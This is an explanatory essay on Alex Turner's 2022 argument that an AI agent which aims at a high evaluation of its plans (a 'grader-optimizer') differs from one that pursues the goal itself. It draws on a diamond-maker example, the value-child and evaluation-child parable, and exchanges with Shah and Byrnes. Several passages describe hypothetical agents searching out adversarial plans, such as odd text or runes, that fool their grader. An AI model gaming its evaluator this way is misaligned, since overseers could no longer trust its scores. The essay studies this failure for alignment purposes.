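# Steering Toward a Goal and Maximising an Evaluation: Two Accounts of What Motivates an AI Agent

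## The question and the ideas it needs

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions, usually many in a row. AI alignment is the field that tries to make such systems do what their designers intend. Much of its theory concerns motivation, meaning what an agent's choices depend on and therefore what it will do in untested situations. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that the field had conflated two kinds of motivation. An agent may aim for something in the world, or it may aim for a high evaluation of its own plans, where the evaluation was designed to track that thing. The question is whether these really are different motivations and, if so, what a designer should do about it.

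### Two diamond makers

Turner's usual example is an AI meant to make diamonds. Diamonds are a convenient goal because people hardly disagree about what a diamond is, so problems in the example can't come from the vagueness of human values.

Suppose a company trains such a system twice, from different random starting points, in a workshop with a press and a stock of carbon. Each morning the system thinks up some plans, a checking program predicts how many diamonds each plan will yield, and the system carries out one of them. Both copies learn to run the press well, but one picks a plan because it expects the plan to produce diamonds, and the other because it expects the checker to predict a high number. As long as the only plans they can think of are new temperatures and pressures, the checker's prediction rises and falls with the actual yield, and the two copies behave alike.

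They come apart once the system can think of a plan for which the number and the yield differ, and can tell that they differ. Say an ordinary plan yields 100 diamonds and the checker predicts 100. Another plan includes some odd text that makes the checker print a million, and it yields nothing. The copy that is after diamonds passes this plan over, since the tray will be empty. The copy that is after the number carries it out, and given what it is after, it has made no mistake. (The diamond-seeking copy can also end up with an empty tray, if its own forecast is wrong. It just has no reason to go looking for plans that make its forecast wrong.)

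Turner calls an agent whose main or only aim is a high score for its plans a grader-optimizer. Its counterpart, a values-executor, makes decisions based on the diamonds themselves. A designer would want to know which one they have built, because the two call for different precautions. With a grader-optimizer, the checker has to be right about every plan the agent can find, including plans the agent found because the checker gets them wrong, and this gets harder as the agent gets smarter. With a values-executor, the worry is that it may have learned to pursue something that went along with diamonds in training, such as clear stones, instead of diamonds. That could also go very badly in a powerful system. But it matters less if some bizarre plan would fool the checker, since the agent isn't trying to fool it.

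Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, compared the grader-optimizer to a superintelligent sociopath who cares only about making toasters, in a world that someone has rigged so that the only way to get toasters is to make diamonds. The rigging might hold, but Turner argued that nobody would choose to depend on it if they could have an agent that cares about diamonds instead.

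### Reinforcement learning in words

Most of the argument about these two agents assumes that the system learned its behaviour by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and correction. Training adjusts the policy, a function that maps the agent's situation to its actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula whose adjustable numbers determine what the agent does.

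Training runs in a loop. The policy acts. A separate piece of software computes a number, the reward, from what happened. An update rule then adjusts the network. In the methods that matter most here, called policy-gradient methods, the rule makes an action more likely in proportion to how much better than expected its result was. Deciding which earlier computations to strengthen or weaken is the job of credit assignment. After very many rounds the network does things that tended to precede reward. (Researchers also talk about a loss, a number that training pushes down instead of up. For the questions at issue, reward and loss play the same role.)

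The policy doesn't need to take the reward as an input in this loop, or to have any concept of it. Turner's illustration is a network that learns to play Pac-Man. It runs into ghosts, which bring negative reward, and dots, which bring positive reward, and the updates change how it responds to each. The network never receives the reward as an input. If someone overwrote the reward code after one update and restored it before the next, the trained network would come out the same. So "it wants reward" doesn't follow from "we trained it with reward" without further argument. Some trained systems may still care about reward. A language model, for instance, has been trained on a great deal of text about reward before it is given any.

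An agent that plans also has a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action. A plan is a course of action that the agent considers before committing to it. A grader is any procedure that takes a plan and returns a score, such as a person reading a proposal, a network trained to imitate that person's judgement, or a module inside the agent. The grader can also be hypothetical. One could define a plan's score as the number of diamonds that a particular clever person, after long thought, would expect it to produce, even if nobody ever asks that person. An agent could still search for plans that this hypothetical grader would misjudge. So the problem Turner has in mind differs from reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the physical device that issues its rewards.

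### Where an evaluation can sit

An evaluation can turn up in three places, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

An evaluation can be used in training. At the end of the day, someone counts the diamonds on the tray and enters a reward, which the update rule uses to change the policy. Turner compares reward used this way to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs will start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws off the ground. The treat is meant to change what the dog does next, and anyone who read it as a statement of the trainer's goal would wrongly conclude that the trainer wants slightly raised paws.

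An evaluation can also be a step in how the agent chooses. The diamond maker considers three settings for the press, forecasts 80, 100 and 95 diamonds, and runs the setting with the highest forecast. People do something like this when they decide how to spend an evening. They imagine a few options and choose the one that appeals to them. Turner describes the good feeling about the plan as a side effect of looking for fun, and the fun as what the person wants.

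The agent can also want a high forecast for its own sake. It then no longer uses the forecast of 100 as a means of getting diamonds, and any plan that raises the forecast will do. A person with the same motivation would rather think up an evening that feels unbeatable in advance than have a good one.

A system can have an evaluation in one of these places without having it in the others. Both copies in the workshop went through the same training, and both may compute the same forecasts when deciding what to do. They differ only in what they want, so we can't tell which copy we have by looking at the reward function or by finding a scoring module inside the network. However, an agent that scored every possible plan and chose the top one would behave much as if it wanted a high score, whatever its designers intended, because the plans it considered would include any that score higher than they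 should. The difference between using an evaluation and wanting a high score therefore depends partly on how the agent gets the plans it scores.

### Outer and inner alignment

Researchers commonly divide the alignment problem into outer alignment, which is finding an objective worth pursuing, and inner alignment, which is getting the agent to pursue it. Outer alignment fails if the company rewards the system for anything its gem scanner accepts and the scanner accepts zirconia. Even with a flawless scanner, inner alignment fails if the system learns to collect shiny things.

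The wording has changed over time. In the original definition, which Turner reproduces, the outer problem is aligning the loss function with what the programmers intend. The inner problem is aligning the trained system's objective with that loss function, if the trained system is itself an optimizer with its own objective. Evan Hubinger, who helped to formulate the terms, later described the task more directly as finding a loss or reward function such that a model optimizing for it would be desirable, then finding a way of training that produces a model that optimizes for it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, said in an interview that one can't generally sort a system's parts into outer and inner. He found the terms most useful for a particular two-step strategy, in which designers first develop an objective that captures what humans want, then build a system that has internalised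 that objective and optimizes for nothing else.

That strategy takes an evaluation used in training and tries to make the agent want to score highly on it. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Christiano, asked whether the objective is a way to rank systems by how well they behave or something the system itself should adopt. Christiano granted that people usually equivocate between the two. If both steps succeed exactly as stated, the company gets the copy that pursues the checker's score, and everything then depends on the checker.

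Turner challenged the division at the end of a series of essays on the forum LessWrong. An earlier essay from 2022, *Reward is not the optimization target*, was about training. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, by Turner and Garrett Baker, is dated 18 November, and *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* restated its argument. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* is dated 29 November, and the essay on inner and outer alignment 2 December. The November and December dates are from GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror of the forum.

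In its notice *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group Turner belonged to, breaks the strategy he was attacking into three steps. Designers capture what they want in a loss function to a very high degree, train the AI with that function, and get the AI to care only about optimizing it. Turner objects to each of these steps.

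Turner points out that nobody has written down an objective that a powerful planner could safely maximise, whether for human values, for diamonds, or even for duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else. Since duplicating a strawberry is not a complicated goal, he infers that the difficulty comes from the method of maximising an objective. He is 95% confident that such objectives have inputs that score well for reasons unrelated to what the designers meant to grade. The failures could also mean that steering powerful systems is hard by any method, and Turner concedes that at first pass they look like evidence for this. The failures alone therefore don't show which explanation is right.

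Turner also argues that the most literal version of outer alignment is impossible. Suppose a physical procedure gives high numbers only when good things are happening, and an agent aims to maximise the procedure's output over a long period. An agent with enough power can always raise the output further by altering the procedure. Building in a penalty for tampering doesn't help, because the penalty applies only until the alteration is finished, and the inflated numbers afterwards outweigh it. This argument is sound, but it concerns agents that want the output of a physical device. It doesn't apply when the objective is a fixed mathematical function of plans, and there Turner has to rely on the difficulty of writing such a function.

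His objection to the training step is the chisel argument, that a reward can produce the right motivation without describing it. He agrees that, other things being equal, it makes sense to reward an AI for good results and penalise it for bad ones. In chess, where the rules define winning exactly, he would reward wins and not worry about what each reward does to the network. But he rejects the further demand that the reward stay correct far outside anything that happens in training, so that a superintelligence could safely maximise it.

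The objection to exact inner alignment uses humans as a counterexample. Human brains contain reward circuitry, and on Turner's account people's values grow out of it. Yet a soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not maximising the output of that circuitry. By the standard of the two-part division, his loyalty to his friends is an inner alignment failure, and so are most of the human values anyone would want an AI to share. Turner concludes that designers who insist on inner alignment rule out the only process known to have produced human-compatible values. He guesses that this argument provides "around a bit or so" of evidence, which means roughly doubling the odds against the outer/inner picture. That seems about right for an analogy between brains and artificial networks, though the essay's tone suggests much stronger evidence.

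Defenders of the division reply that, in practice, designers can write a reward function but not an agent's values. Turner accepts this, but answers that an inner-aligned network would also need some definite internal structure, that nobody has described that structure in any detail, and that producing it would take the same understanding of training that his own approach needs. He deliberately offers no replacement scheme in the essay, so at this point the comparison is between a plan with known problems and a direction of research.

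The target is also narrower than the title suggests. Hubinger had himself written that the biggest mistake in the terminology was the presumption that the way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned loss function and then a model that optimizes for it. In private he gave Turner a looser version, in which a reward for gold coins sets the goal of an agent that cares about gold coins. Turner tested this on a case where an observer watches through one-way glass as an AI runs mazes, and presses a reward button whenever the AI seems to touch a gold coin. Replacing the glass with a convincing video screen would fool the observer. But if training has produced an AI that wants gold coins, that weakness is harmless, because the AI has no wish to exploit it. Turner finds the looser version largely compatible with his own view. In a dialogue he wrote, which Hubinger affirmed as a reasonable representation,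 Hubinger accepts this logic but replies that to get the gold-coin AI in the first place, the trainer will probably need rewards good enough to rule out silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception during training, so graders that can be fooled are still a concern.

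## The two kinds of agent defined

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner and Baker explain the difference with a parable. A boy has been goofing off at school and getting into trouble, and his mother wants him to take his education seriously and have a good life. Suppose she can decide exactly what he cares about. If she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, he becomes what Turner and Baker call value-child. If she instead makes him care, very strongly, about doing things that she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, he becomes evaluation-child.

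Every day each boy chooses a plan. Value-child predicts what a plan will lead to, and if that includes slacking off, he doesn't want the plan and drops it. Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother. He uses it to evaluate each plan: the model predicts the consequences, rates the plan for hard work and for behaviour, and adds the two ratings. He then carries out the highest-scoring plan he could find.

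While the mother is smarter than her son, it hardly matters which kind of boy he is. He thinks of plans like doing his homework or skipping it, and she judges those well enough. In both versions of the story, he is finally learning something and she starts to relax.

Then evaluation-child gets a bit smarter and understands his mother better, including her mistakes. She has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, would rate a plan slightly higher if it kept her son near the teacher. His mental model of her now has the same bias, so he works a little less and spends a little more time around the gym. Value-child could know about the crush too, but it wouldn't change how hard he works.

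As the boys become far more intelligent, evaluation-child begins to study his model of his mother on purpose. He sketches out her way of judging plans as if it were a computer program, and finds that she is a flawed judge, like anyone. Perhaps the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9 if he writes a strange series of runes on an unused blackboard and cocks his head 63 degrees to the left. That is now his best plan, even if his real mother never sees the blackboard, because he cares about the rating his model gives the plan. Once he is superintelligent, he could recite an argument so persuasive that the model returns the largest number it can represent, and by then his choices have nothing to do with school.

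Value-child wants to stay hard-working, because a future self who cared less about hard work would work less. He thinks about how his values might drift and how to prevent it, though he sometimes eats too much candy and ends up liking it more than he intended. If he becomes superintelligent, he may transform the world around whatever "working hard" means to him. Turner and Baker admit that this could easily go wrong. They claim only that, if it does, it won't be because he searched for plans that fool a judge.

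In both versions the mother gets exactly the son she chose. Evaluation-child isn't the result of a botched upbringing, and making him more faithful to her judgement wouldn't help. That is the parable's strength, but it also limits what the parable can show, because it assumes she can produce value-child at all. In the comments Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these questions, asked how one would make a child care about working hard. The story shows which of the two boys a parent should want, but not how to raise him.

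### The grader-optimizer

Evaluation-child is a grader-optimizer. Write p for a plan and G(p) for the score that a grader gives it. A grader-optimizer looks for

p* = argmax G(p),

the plan with the highest score among all plans. For evaluation-child, p is a way of spending the school day and G(p) is the sum of the two ratings. Turner specifies that G applies to plans as the agent itself represents them in its thinking. The formula therefore doesn't mention what happens when someone carries the plan out, except so far as G takes that into account.

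On its own, the formula would cover anyone who compares three plans and picks the one they rate highest, and Turner doesn't want to count everyone. So he adds a condition about why the agent is planning. In a grader-optimizer, high evaluations are the "motivating cause" of the planning. Evaluation-child plans because he wants a plan that rates highly, so finding one achieves his goal. Value-child also ends up with a plan he thinks well of, but he wanted to do an honest day's work, and his good opinion of the plan is a side effect. In a note added to the original essay in December 2022, Turner also says that having a grader somewhere in the process isn't enough to make an agent a grader-optimizer.

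A grader-optimizer can still care about what happens in the world, since plans that really produce diamonds often get high scores. But it values the diamonds only as a means to a high score, and abandons them when it finds a better means.

A grader-optimizer also doesn't have to be good at finding high scores. Evaluation-child has the same motivation at six, when he can think of four plans, as he will have when he is superintelligent. Turner explicitly distinguished an agent's competence at reaching its goals from how closely it approximates argmax. But he also applies the term to a system that searches every possible plan for the highest score, even if nobody would say that it "wants" anything. A system can therefore qualify either through what it is trying to do or through the search procedure it runs. Examples of the first kind of agent are easier to recognise than to define, and Turner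 later told a critic that he was still somewhat confused about exactly where the boundary is. One of his attempts at a definition was that a grader-optimizer plans over how the grader would evaluate a plan, instead of just using the grader to promote or demote plans.

The definition covers some designs that researchers have seriously proposed. An approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action it expects its overseer to approve of most, is a grader-optimizer if it cares about the approval for its own sake. An AI that optimizes for what humanity would say about each possible history of the universe is also a grader-optimizer, but an AI that simply has human values is not. Turner also excludes a more exotic design, in which an AI works out what program a wiser branch of humanity would recommend, runs it, and shuts itself off. Such an AI would consult the wiser people to find out what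 to do rather than search for the plan that most impresses them, though Turner doubts that anyone could build it in time.

### What the definition leaves out

Several of Turner's readers thought he was attacking things he did not object to, and much of his later writing on the subject clarifies his position.

Turner and Baker were criticising designs in which the finished agent is supposed to aim at the grader's output. This was misread as an objection to grading an agent during training. The definition doesn't cover reward used to shape an agent, and when they consider the suggestion that designers use a grader to build a concern for diamonds into the agent, they answer "Sure."

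Another misreading concerned tampering with the grader. A commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* thought that Turner switched between a physical grader that the agent's actions can affect and a grader that evaluates plans inside the agent's head. Turner replied that none of the essay's arguments need a grader that the agent can physically manipulate, and he promised to edit the essay to say so. His example of a hypothetical grader is Albert Einstein. Einstein is dead, so nobody can bribe him, but a clever planner could still look for plans that he would have overrated.

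The difference matters because a well-known remedy for tampering doesn't help here. An agent that tries to maximise the output of a box that issues rewards has a reason to tamper with the box. Daniel Dewey, who wrote on how an agent could learn what to value, described a different design, in which the agent uses the box as it works today to judge possible futures. The agent may consider a future in which it has swapped the box, but today's box assigns no value to the swap, so the agent leaves the box alone.

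Turner points out that evaluation-child already works this way. The child uses his present model of his mother to evaluate each plan and acts on the result. He doesn't need to alter the model, because he can keep changing the plan until the model's output is ridiculously high. An agent with Dewey's design can therefore still be a grader-optimizer, if its goal is to get high scores from the box.

An agent that scores a few options before choosing, like the people choosing how to spend an evening, isn't a grader-optimizer unless its goal is the high score. Halfway through choosing, a person may even wonder what would make them feel better about a plan, usually because a bad feeling suggests that something is wrong with the plan and they want to fix it.

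Turner also told a commenter that he didn't think designers could avoid planning, or needed to. He said he usually considers at most three plans himself, and that his choice depends mostly on which ideas occur to him and which of them he decides to think about further. Wei Dai asked whether this isn't still argmax, only over a smaller set. Turner resisted the label because it draws attention away from how the plans got into the set. The size of the set doesn't determine whether someone is a grader-optimizer, since a man who considers only three ways of deluding himself and picks the most convincing is still one.

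### The values-executor

Value-child is a values-executor, an agent whose decisions depend on how its choices affect something in the world. Charles Foster, who defended Turner's distinction in the comments, made this more exact by defining an agent's "decision factor" as what its decisions are ultimately sensitive to. The decision factor is the grader's verdict for a diamond-making grader-optimizer and the diamonds for a diamond-making values-executor.

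We can separate the two agents by varying either the studying or the rating while holding the other fixed. Suppose value-child and evaluation-child can each choose between two afternoons of equally hard study, one in the library and one within sight of the gym. Value-child has no reason to prefer either, but evaluation-child chooses the afternoon near the gym because its rating is a little higher. Now suppose their mother would give the same rating to an afternoon of studying and an afternoon of only appearing to study. Evaluation-child is indifferent, while value-child wants to study.

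Both agents act on what they believe, so both can be wrong. Someone could trick a diamond-valuing agent into making cubic zirconia, an imitation diamond. It would still be a values-executor, because it chose the plan for the diamonds it expected to get. Foster also stresses that designers don't have to give a values-executor a fixed method for judging plans. It can look for better ways to check whether a plan will work, since a mistaken forecast would leave it with fewer diamonds. A grader-optimizer also benefits from forecasting accurately, but it needs to forecast the grader's evaluation.

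The word "executor" reflects an unusual view of values. Turner uses "values" to mean influences on decisions, which he also calls shards. In this sense, "I value doing well at school" means that, in a range of situations, something in the speaker's decision-making favours plans that lead to learning, good grades and the respect of their classmates. The influence can be strong in some situations and absent in others. A common picture in AI theory instead treats an agent's values as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible future, and the agent acts well by choosing the action with the highest expected number. Turner's description does not require the influences to derive from an overall score of this kind.

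### A liking for candy

Turner's worked example is a person who values candy. He imagines that part of this value consists of the following rules in the person's brain:

1. If the thing at the centre of the visual field looks like candy, grab it.
2. If hunger is above 50 and the sugar level is below 6, and the plan under consideration could lead to candy, tell the planning machinery to make getting candy a subgoal.
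3. If someone has just said "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

The numbers are invented, and a real liking for candy would involve a few thousand such rules, which the person acquired through tens of thousands of rewarding experiences. Grabbing and salivating are close to reflexes, but the rule about subgoals uses the same general planning machinery that the person uses for everything else. Crude rules can therefore produce behaviour that looks ahead. For example, the person might work out that the shop shuts at six and that they have to leave now.

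Turner says that maximising this person's candy value is, taken literally, a type error. In programming, that means applying an operation to the wrong kind of object, such as dividing a word by three. Maximising requires a quantity that can be larger or smaller. The candy value is part of the person's policy, which takes a mental situation and returns an action. If the person hears the word "candy" while their hunger is at 30, the salivation rule returns salivation. Salivation isn't a number, and the rules don't have to rank it above or below grabbing.

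We could make up a number to maximise, such as how fast the neurons in the candy circuit fire, and then search for whatever experience makes them fire fastest. Turner thinks the search would probably find some bizarre input that overstimulates the circuit without involving candy, even though the person likes candy in a normal way. He therefore thinks that scanning someone's brain and copying out their values wouldn't produce a safe target for maximisation. Even a value as simple as a liking for candy doesn't come in a form that one can sensibly maximise, so the complexity of human values isn't the reason.

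Turner admits that "type error" is in a sense pedantic. People who talk about maximising their values often mean doing something as great as possible by their own standards, and he doesn't object to that. The argument is also more convincing for salivation than for planning. If the person is choosing between two shops, something in their head has to favour one of them, and it may well do so by scoring each. In Turner's own pseudocode for a diamond-valuing agent, the diamond shard returns a value that the planner compares with an earlier one. The candy example therefore shows that a value needn't be a score, but a value may still contain one.

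Turner says that values steer optimization and are not what gets optimized. Evaluation-child's search targets the rating, so a more capable search puts more pressure on the rating. In the candy case, the rules start the search and direct it toward candy. A better planner gets the person more candy, but no part of the person is trying to make the rules fire as strongly as possible.

It also follows that there is no single correct version of the value. The person would almost certainly still value candy if we deleted the salivation rule, lowered its hunger threshold from 20 to 14, or had it respond to "sweets" instead of "candy". But some changes do matter. If we replaced the concept of candy with the concept of a flower throughout, we would get someone who eats flowers when hungry. Whether the person still cares about candy depends on how much of the concept survives, how many situations the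 rules apply in, how strongly they influence decisions there, and how often those situations arise.

This tolerance is only partly reassuring. Foster noted that, because of the same dependence on context, an influence that designers instil in one kind of situation may fail to activate in another where they wanted it. The rules can also be aimed at the wrong thing altogether. Turner says that if a superintelligent AI primarily values something like paperclips and doesn't care about people, people will die. A missing concern for humans therefore can't be dismissed as a minor imperfection in an agent's values, as a missing rule about salivation can.

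### Value-child's morning at school

Some of Turner's readers doubted that a mind like value-child's could exist, because they didn't see how an agent could plan effectively without ultimately searching for the plan with the highest score. Turner replied with what he calls an extremely detailed speculative story, which covers a few seconds of value-child's thought on his first day at school with his new values. The boy's friends greet him outside the building and start talking about Fortnite, a video game he likes.

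1. **Prediction.** Value-child expects that the conversation will keep his mind on the game and that he will daydream in class. He would then learn less. This lowers his forecast of the things his new values respond to, and he cringes slightly.

2. **A noticed shortfall.** His planning machinery comes up with an example of what he wants from the day, which is to pay rapt attention in Mr Buck's maths class. His forecast for that class is that he will still be somewhat distracted. The gap between the two draws his attention because one of his active values depends on it.

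3. **A query to the world model.** He has learned to respond to such gaps by asking, in effect, why he is predicting this. The answer is that he is standing near friends who will go on talking about Fortnite. Thoughts about the game are rewarding in themselves and lead to more thoughts about the game, and they will follow him into the classroom.

4. **A correction.** His world model also contains an old prediction that he will pay only token attention in class, just enough to avoid being caught out. That was true of him yesterday. It conflicts with a newer prediction that takes account of his new values, so he recomputes and discards it. He still expects to daydream, though less than he would have before.

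5. **A subgoal.** He now has a simple causal chain, in which hearing more about Fortnite leads to distraction in class. His values count against staying with his friends and in favour of breaking the chain. The subgoal becomes to get away from them.

6. **An action.** He asks his friend Steven whether he managed the third maths problem, says that he wants to talk about it, and starts walking away.

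The boy experiences hardly any of this. He feels uncomfortable with the conversation and notices that he is looking for an excuse to leave.

A values-executor does evaluate, and the boy in the story does so at several points. He judges the expected distraction to be bad when he cringes, he compares the class he wants with the class he expects, and his values weigh against staying put. But he is trying to change how much attention he will pay in Mr Buck's class. He learns from the forecast that there is a problem, and he works out what to do about it by asking what caused the forecast.

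The correction in the middle of the story helps to show the difference. When value-child discards the old prediction, his forecast for the class improves, but he discards it because it was out of date. If it had been accurate, he would have had to keep it and deal with the bad news. Someone who only wanted a favourable forecast would discard an accurate prediction as readily as an outdated one, and would have no need to leave the conversation.

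Suppose evaluation-child is outside the same school. He might also walk away from his friends, because doing so would get a good rating from his model of his mother. But when he notices a low number, it is a low rating, and its causes include how his mother judges things. He could try to raise it by doing something about his friends' noise or by using her soft spot for the gym teacher. He may plan exactly as well as value-child and start from the same predictions, but he can arrive at different plans because he is looking for ways to raise the rating.

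The story is modest evidence. It shows that one can describe purposeful planning in some detail without a step where the agent searches all plans for the one it would rate highest. It doesn't show that human brains work like this, or that a trained network would. Turner also begins the story after the new values are in place, so it doesn't address the difficulty of instilling them.

### Two men called Bill

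Turner ends his second attempt at explaining the idea with a quiz about a man called Bill. In one scenario, Bill sees that his workshop windows are shattered and realises that his diamonds are gone. He wonders whether to plan how to think about the problem, but he would probably lose diamonds by delaying, so he relies on habit. Calling the police seems promising, but he spends a few more seconds on alternatives because in the past he did worse when he seized on his first idea. He considers listing other explanations for the disappearance, but decides against it because he expects it would slightly reduce his chance of finding the diamonds in time. Turner asks whether this Bill is a grader-optimizer.

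In the other scenario, Bill flops down on his bed, glad to be alone. He has only ever wanted to think that he has real diamonds, and he doesn't care how he comes to believe it. As a child he would imagine plans like "I go to school and also have tons of diamonds", which briefly tricked him into thinking he had found a plan that led to tons of diamonds. Later he studied psychology and neuroscience to learn how his brain worked and how to delude himself better. Is he a grader-optimizer?

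Turner's answers are no for the Bill in the workshop and yes for the Bill on the bed. The Bill in the workshop does evaluate things constantly. He rates the police as promising, and he even rates the prospect of further thought. But he drops a line of thought when he expects it to leave him with fewer diamonds, and an evaluation is useful to him only if it is accurate, so he has no use for a plan that merely strikes him as excellent. Turner's story makes plain that his habit of looking for a second idea came from past reward, but he is thinking about where the diamonds went, not about reward.

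The Bill on the bed puts at least as much thought into his problem, and he may know more about diamonds. His childhood plan is a small-scale version of the runes on the blackboard. It includes the words "have tons of diamonds" but no step for getting them, and it briefly fooled the part of him that judged plans. As an adult he does research to find better ways to fool it. If the police rang to say that they had found a bag of diamonds with his name on it, he would be pleased, and he would be just as pleased if it weren't true, provided he never found out.

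Turner notes that the story does not specify which grader this Bill is trying to satisfy. He may want his actual brain to register later that he has diamonds. Surgery on his brain would then be enough, which comes close to the tampering that Turner set aside. Or he may want to come up with a plan that an abstract version of his own judgement would call promising, whatever later happens to his brain. The definition covers him on either reading, because he is using his wits to get a high evaluation rather than to get diamonds.

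## Whether the two descriptions pick out different agents

A values-executor has to compare plans somehow, and if it compares them by a number, it can look like a grader-optimizer with a different name. The best evidence for this doubt is Turner's own pseudocode (an informal sketch of a program) for an agent that cares about diamonds, in an appendix to *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*. A function called diamondShard takes the predicted consequences of a plan and returns a number. If a change to the plan raises the number, the agent keeps the change.

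### The planner in Turner's code

In the diamond workshop, with invented numbers, the program would run like this:

1. The agent starts with an empty plan, which is to do nothing. Its world model predicts what would follow, and diamondShard turns the prediction into a number. The tray would stay empty, so the number is 0.
2. A generative model, which is a part of the agent that has learned to suggest things, proposes five changes to the plan. One might be to heat the press to its usual temperature.
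3. The agent predicts the consequences of the plan with that change in it, and diamondShard returns 80.
4. Since 80 is more than 0, the agent adopts the changed plan, and 80 becomes the number to beat. If the number hadn't risen, the agent would have tried the next suggestion.
5. The agent asks for five more changes, this time to the plan that includes the press. It goes on until the generative model can't find an improvement, and then carries the plan out.

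A plan can consist of more planning. If the best plan so far is to spend the morning looking for a better way to run the press, carrying it out starts another search, perhaps by a different method.

(These steps follow the comments in the code. The code itself has slips. At one point it predicts the consequences of the old plan where it needs the new one, so a computer that took it literally would never accept a change. Turner says that he wrote it quickly and that it leaves a lot out.)

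The code surprised Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher. It looked to him like a completely standard planner, and he would have expected Turner to call it a grader-optimizer. The generative model and the loop seemed to him to serve only to find changes that make diamondShard return a high number. He asked why that isn't optimizing the output of a grader, and what Turner would have to alter to make the program a grader-optimizer.

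Turner's first answer was to replace diamondShard with a function that assigns value to diamondShard's output. Shah wrote out how the two functions would differ. The original evaluates the predicted future by how many diamonds it contains, while the replacement evaluates the same future by the number the diamond grader gives. The rest of the program stays the same.

Shah thought the smallness of the change counted against Turner. Both versions pick plans by a model's output. The diamond version relies on the world model, and the grade version relies on the world model and the grader. If the grader evaluates each plan carefully and gives low marks to plans that would trick it later, the grade version might produce plenty of diamonds. Which version does better would then depend on how well the grader detects such plans.

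But a small change in a program can greatly affect what it does. Suppose the generative model proposes feeding the grader some odd text, and the world model correctly predicts a huge grade and an empty tray. The diamond version rejects the proposal because it would yield no diamonds, while the grade version accepts it because the grade is huge. Shah agreed that an agent like the grade version would plan to attack the evaluator, and that Turner's planner would reject such plans. So the two motives do differ in the code, even though both versions score their plans. Shah still doubted whether this difference makes one of them better to build.

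Turner later said that his first answer was incomplete, because the generative model would differ as well. He compared an animal-welfare activist with a businessman. They judge plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because years of caring about different things have taught them different things. Likewise, an agent whose training strengthened whatever raised the grade would tend to come up with ideas like studying how the grader works, while an agent whose training led it to care about diamonds would mostly come up with ideas about diamonds. Shah did not dispute this, but pointed out that it depends on how the agent was trained, and that Turner's comparison of the two motives had otherwise left training out. That seems right, since the pseudocode simply assumes a generative model with good habits.

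Shah also tried out definitions of his own. One was that a grader-optimizer is an agent whose planner models the grader. This fails because Turner expects a thoughtful diamond-seeker to model its own judgement too, in order to protect it. Another required that the grader would itself rate a plan to trick it favourably. Turner rejected this as well, because in the case he had in mind the diamond grader plays no part in choosing the plan. It is a mostly dormant module, and another part of the agent plans around it.

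### Crude graders

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems modelled on the brain might work, thought that Turner was really objecting to simple graders, meaning ones that nobody updates, that judge a plan only by its consequences, and that are applied to a vast range of strange plans. As a counterexample he described a grader made of a billion patterns, each with a grade attached. It compares a plan with all of them and takes a weighted average of their grades. Deleting a few patterns would leave the grader working as before, just as Turner's candy lover still likes candy without the rule about salivating.

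The counterexample refutes one of Turner's claims. If a grader can lose some of its parts without harm, tolerating missing parts can't be what distinguishes values from graders. But Byrnes's description doesn't fit the parable of the two boys very well. Evaluation-child's model of his mother is about as complicated as a person, and he keeps improving it. Things go wrong because he wants a high rating from the model, and he would still want that if the model were more detailed.

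In an earlier comment, Byrnes had distinguished two claims that he thought Turner was conflating. The first is that an agent's algorithm may list several plans and have some part that grades them. In people, he suggested, the grade is roughly the feeling that something is a good idea, so saying that people act on their grades is close to a tautology, since this only means that they do what they feel motivated to do. The second is that the agent's picture of the world includes its own grader, and that its favourite plans are the ones that lead to a high grade in that picture. This describes a hedonist, someone who works out how to have very positive feelings about their own thoughts and then does whatever brings them about.

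Turner replied that he had kept expecting to find a point of disagreement but hadn't found one. He wasn't objecting to an agent that has a grader in its head. The two later talked, and Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

Byrnes's separation resolves most of the puzzle about the code. The diamond version of the program uses a number to compare plans, but it doesn't make plans about that number. This would be easy to miss in a system whose code nobody can read, because both kinds of agent would contain something that looks like a scoring module.

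### A utility function for everything

A more abstract objection says that every agent maximises some evaluation, whatever it looks like inside. The proof is short. Take any policy that never acts at random, and let h be a complete history of what the agent sees and does. Define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy would take, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy always gets 1, the highest possible score, so the policy maximises U. Value-child, for example, maximises a function that gives 1 to histories in which he walks away from conversations about Fortnite and otherwise acts as he would have anyway.

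The proof is correct, but we learn little about value-child from it. Nothing in his head needs to compute this function, and we could apply it to a new situation only if we already knew what he would do there. Even a rock lying still maximises a utility function of this sort. Shah himself had used the construction in a 2018 essay to argue that calling something a utility maximiser tells us little about how it will behave.

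The construction also can't reproduce the danger Turner had in mind. Evaluation-child is dangerous because some plans get a rating they don't deserve, and he looks for them. The made-up function has no undeserved ratings for the policy to find, because its ratings just repeat what the policy does. A correspondent of Turner's proposed a similar case, a grader that gives 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else. An agent that maximises this grade does exactly that. Turner conceded the point, since such a grader has no errors to exploit. But its designer has already chosen the plan, so the grader can't be used to get an AI to come up with plans the designer couldn't have thought of.

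A less trivial version of the objection uses a natural utility function, such as the number of diamonds. A diamond-seeker that chooses sensibly may well act as if it were maximising the expected number of diamonds. Turner's distinction can allow this, because the number of diamonds on the tray is a fact about the world, and preferring more of them doesn't by itself mean preferring a high forecast.

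### What a decision is sensitive to

Foster's notion of a decision factor gives a more exact way to distinguish the two descriptions. He asks which conditions an agent's decision-making is ultimately sensitive to, given how it works internally, because those conditions will determine the agent's choices in untested situations.

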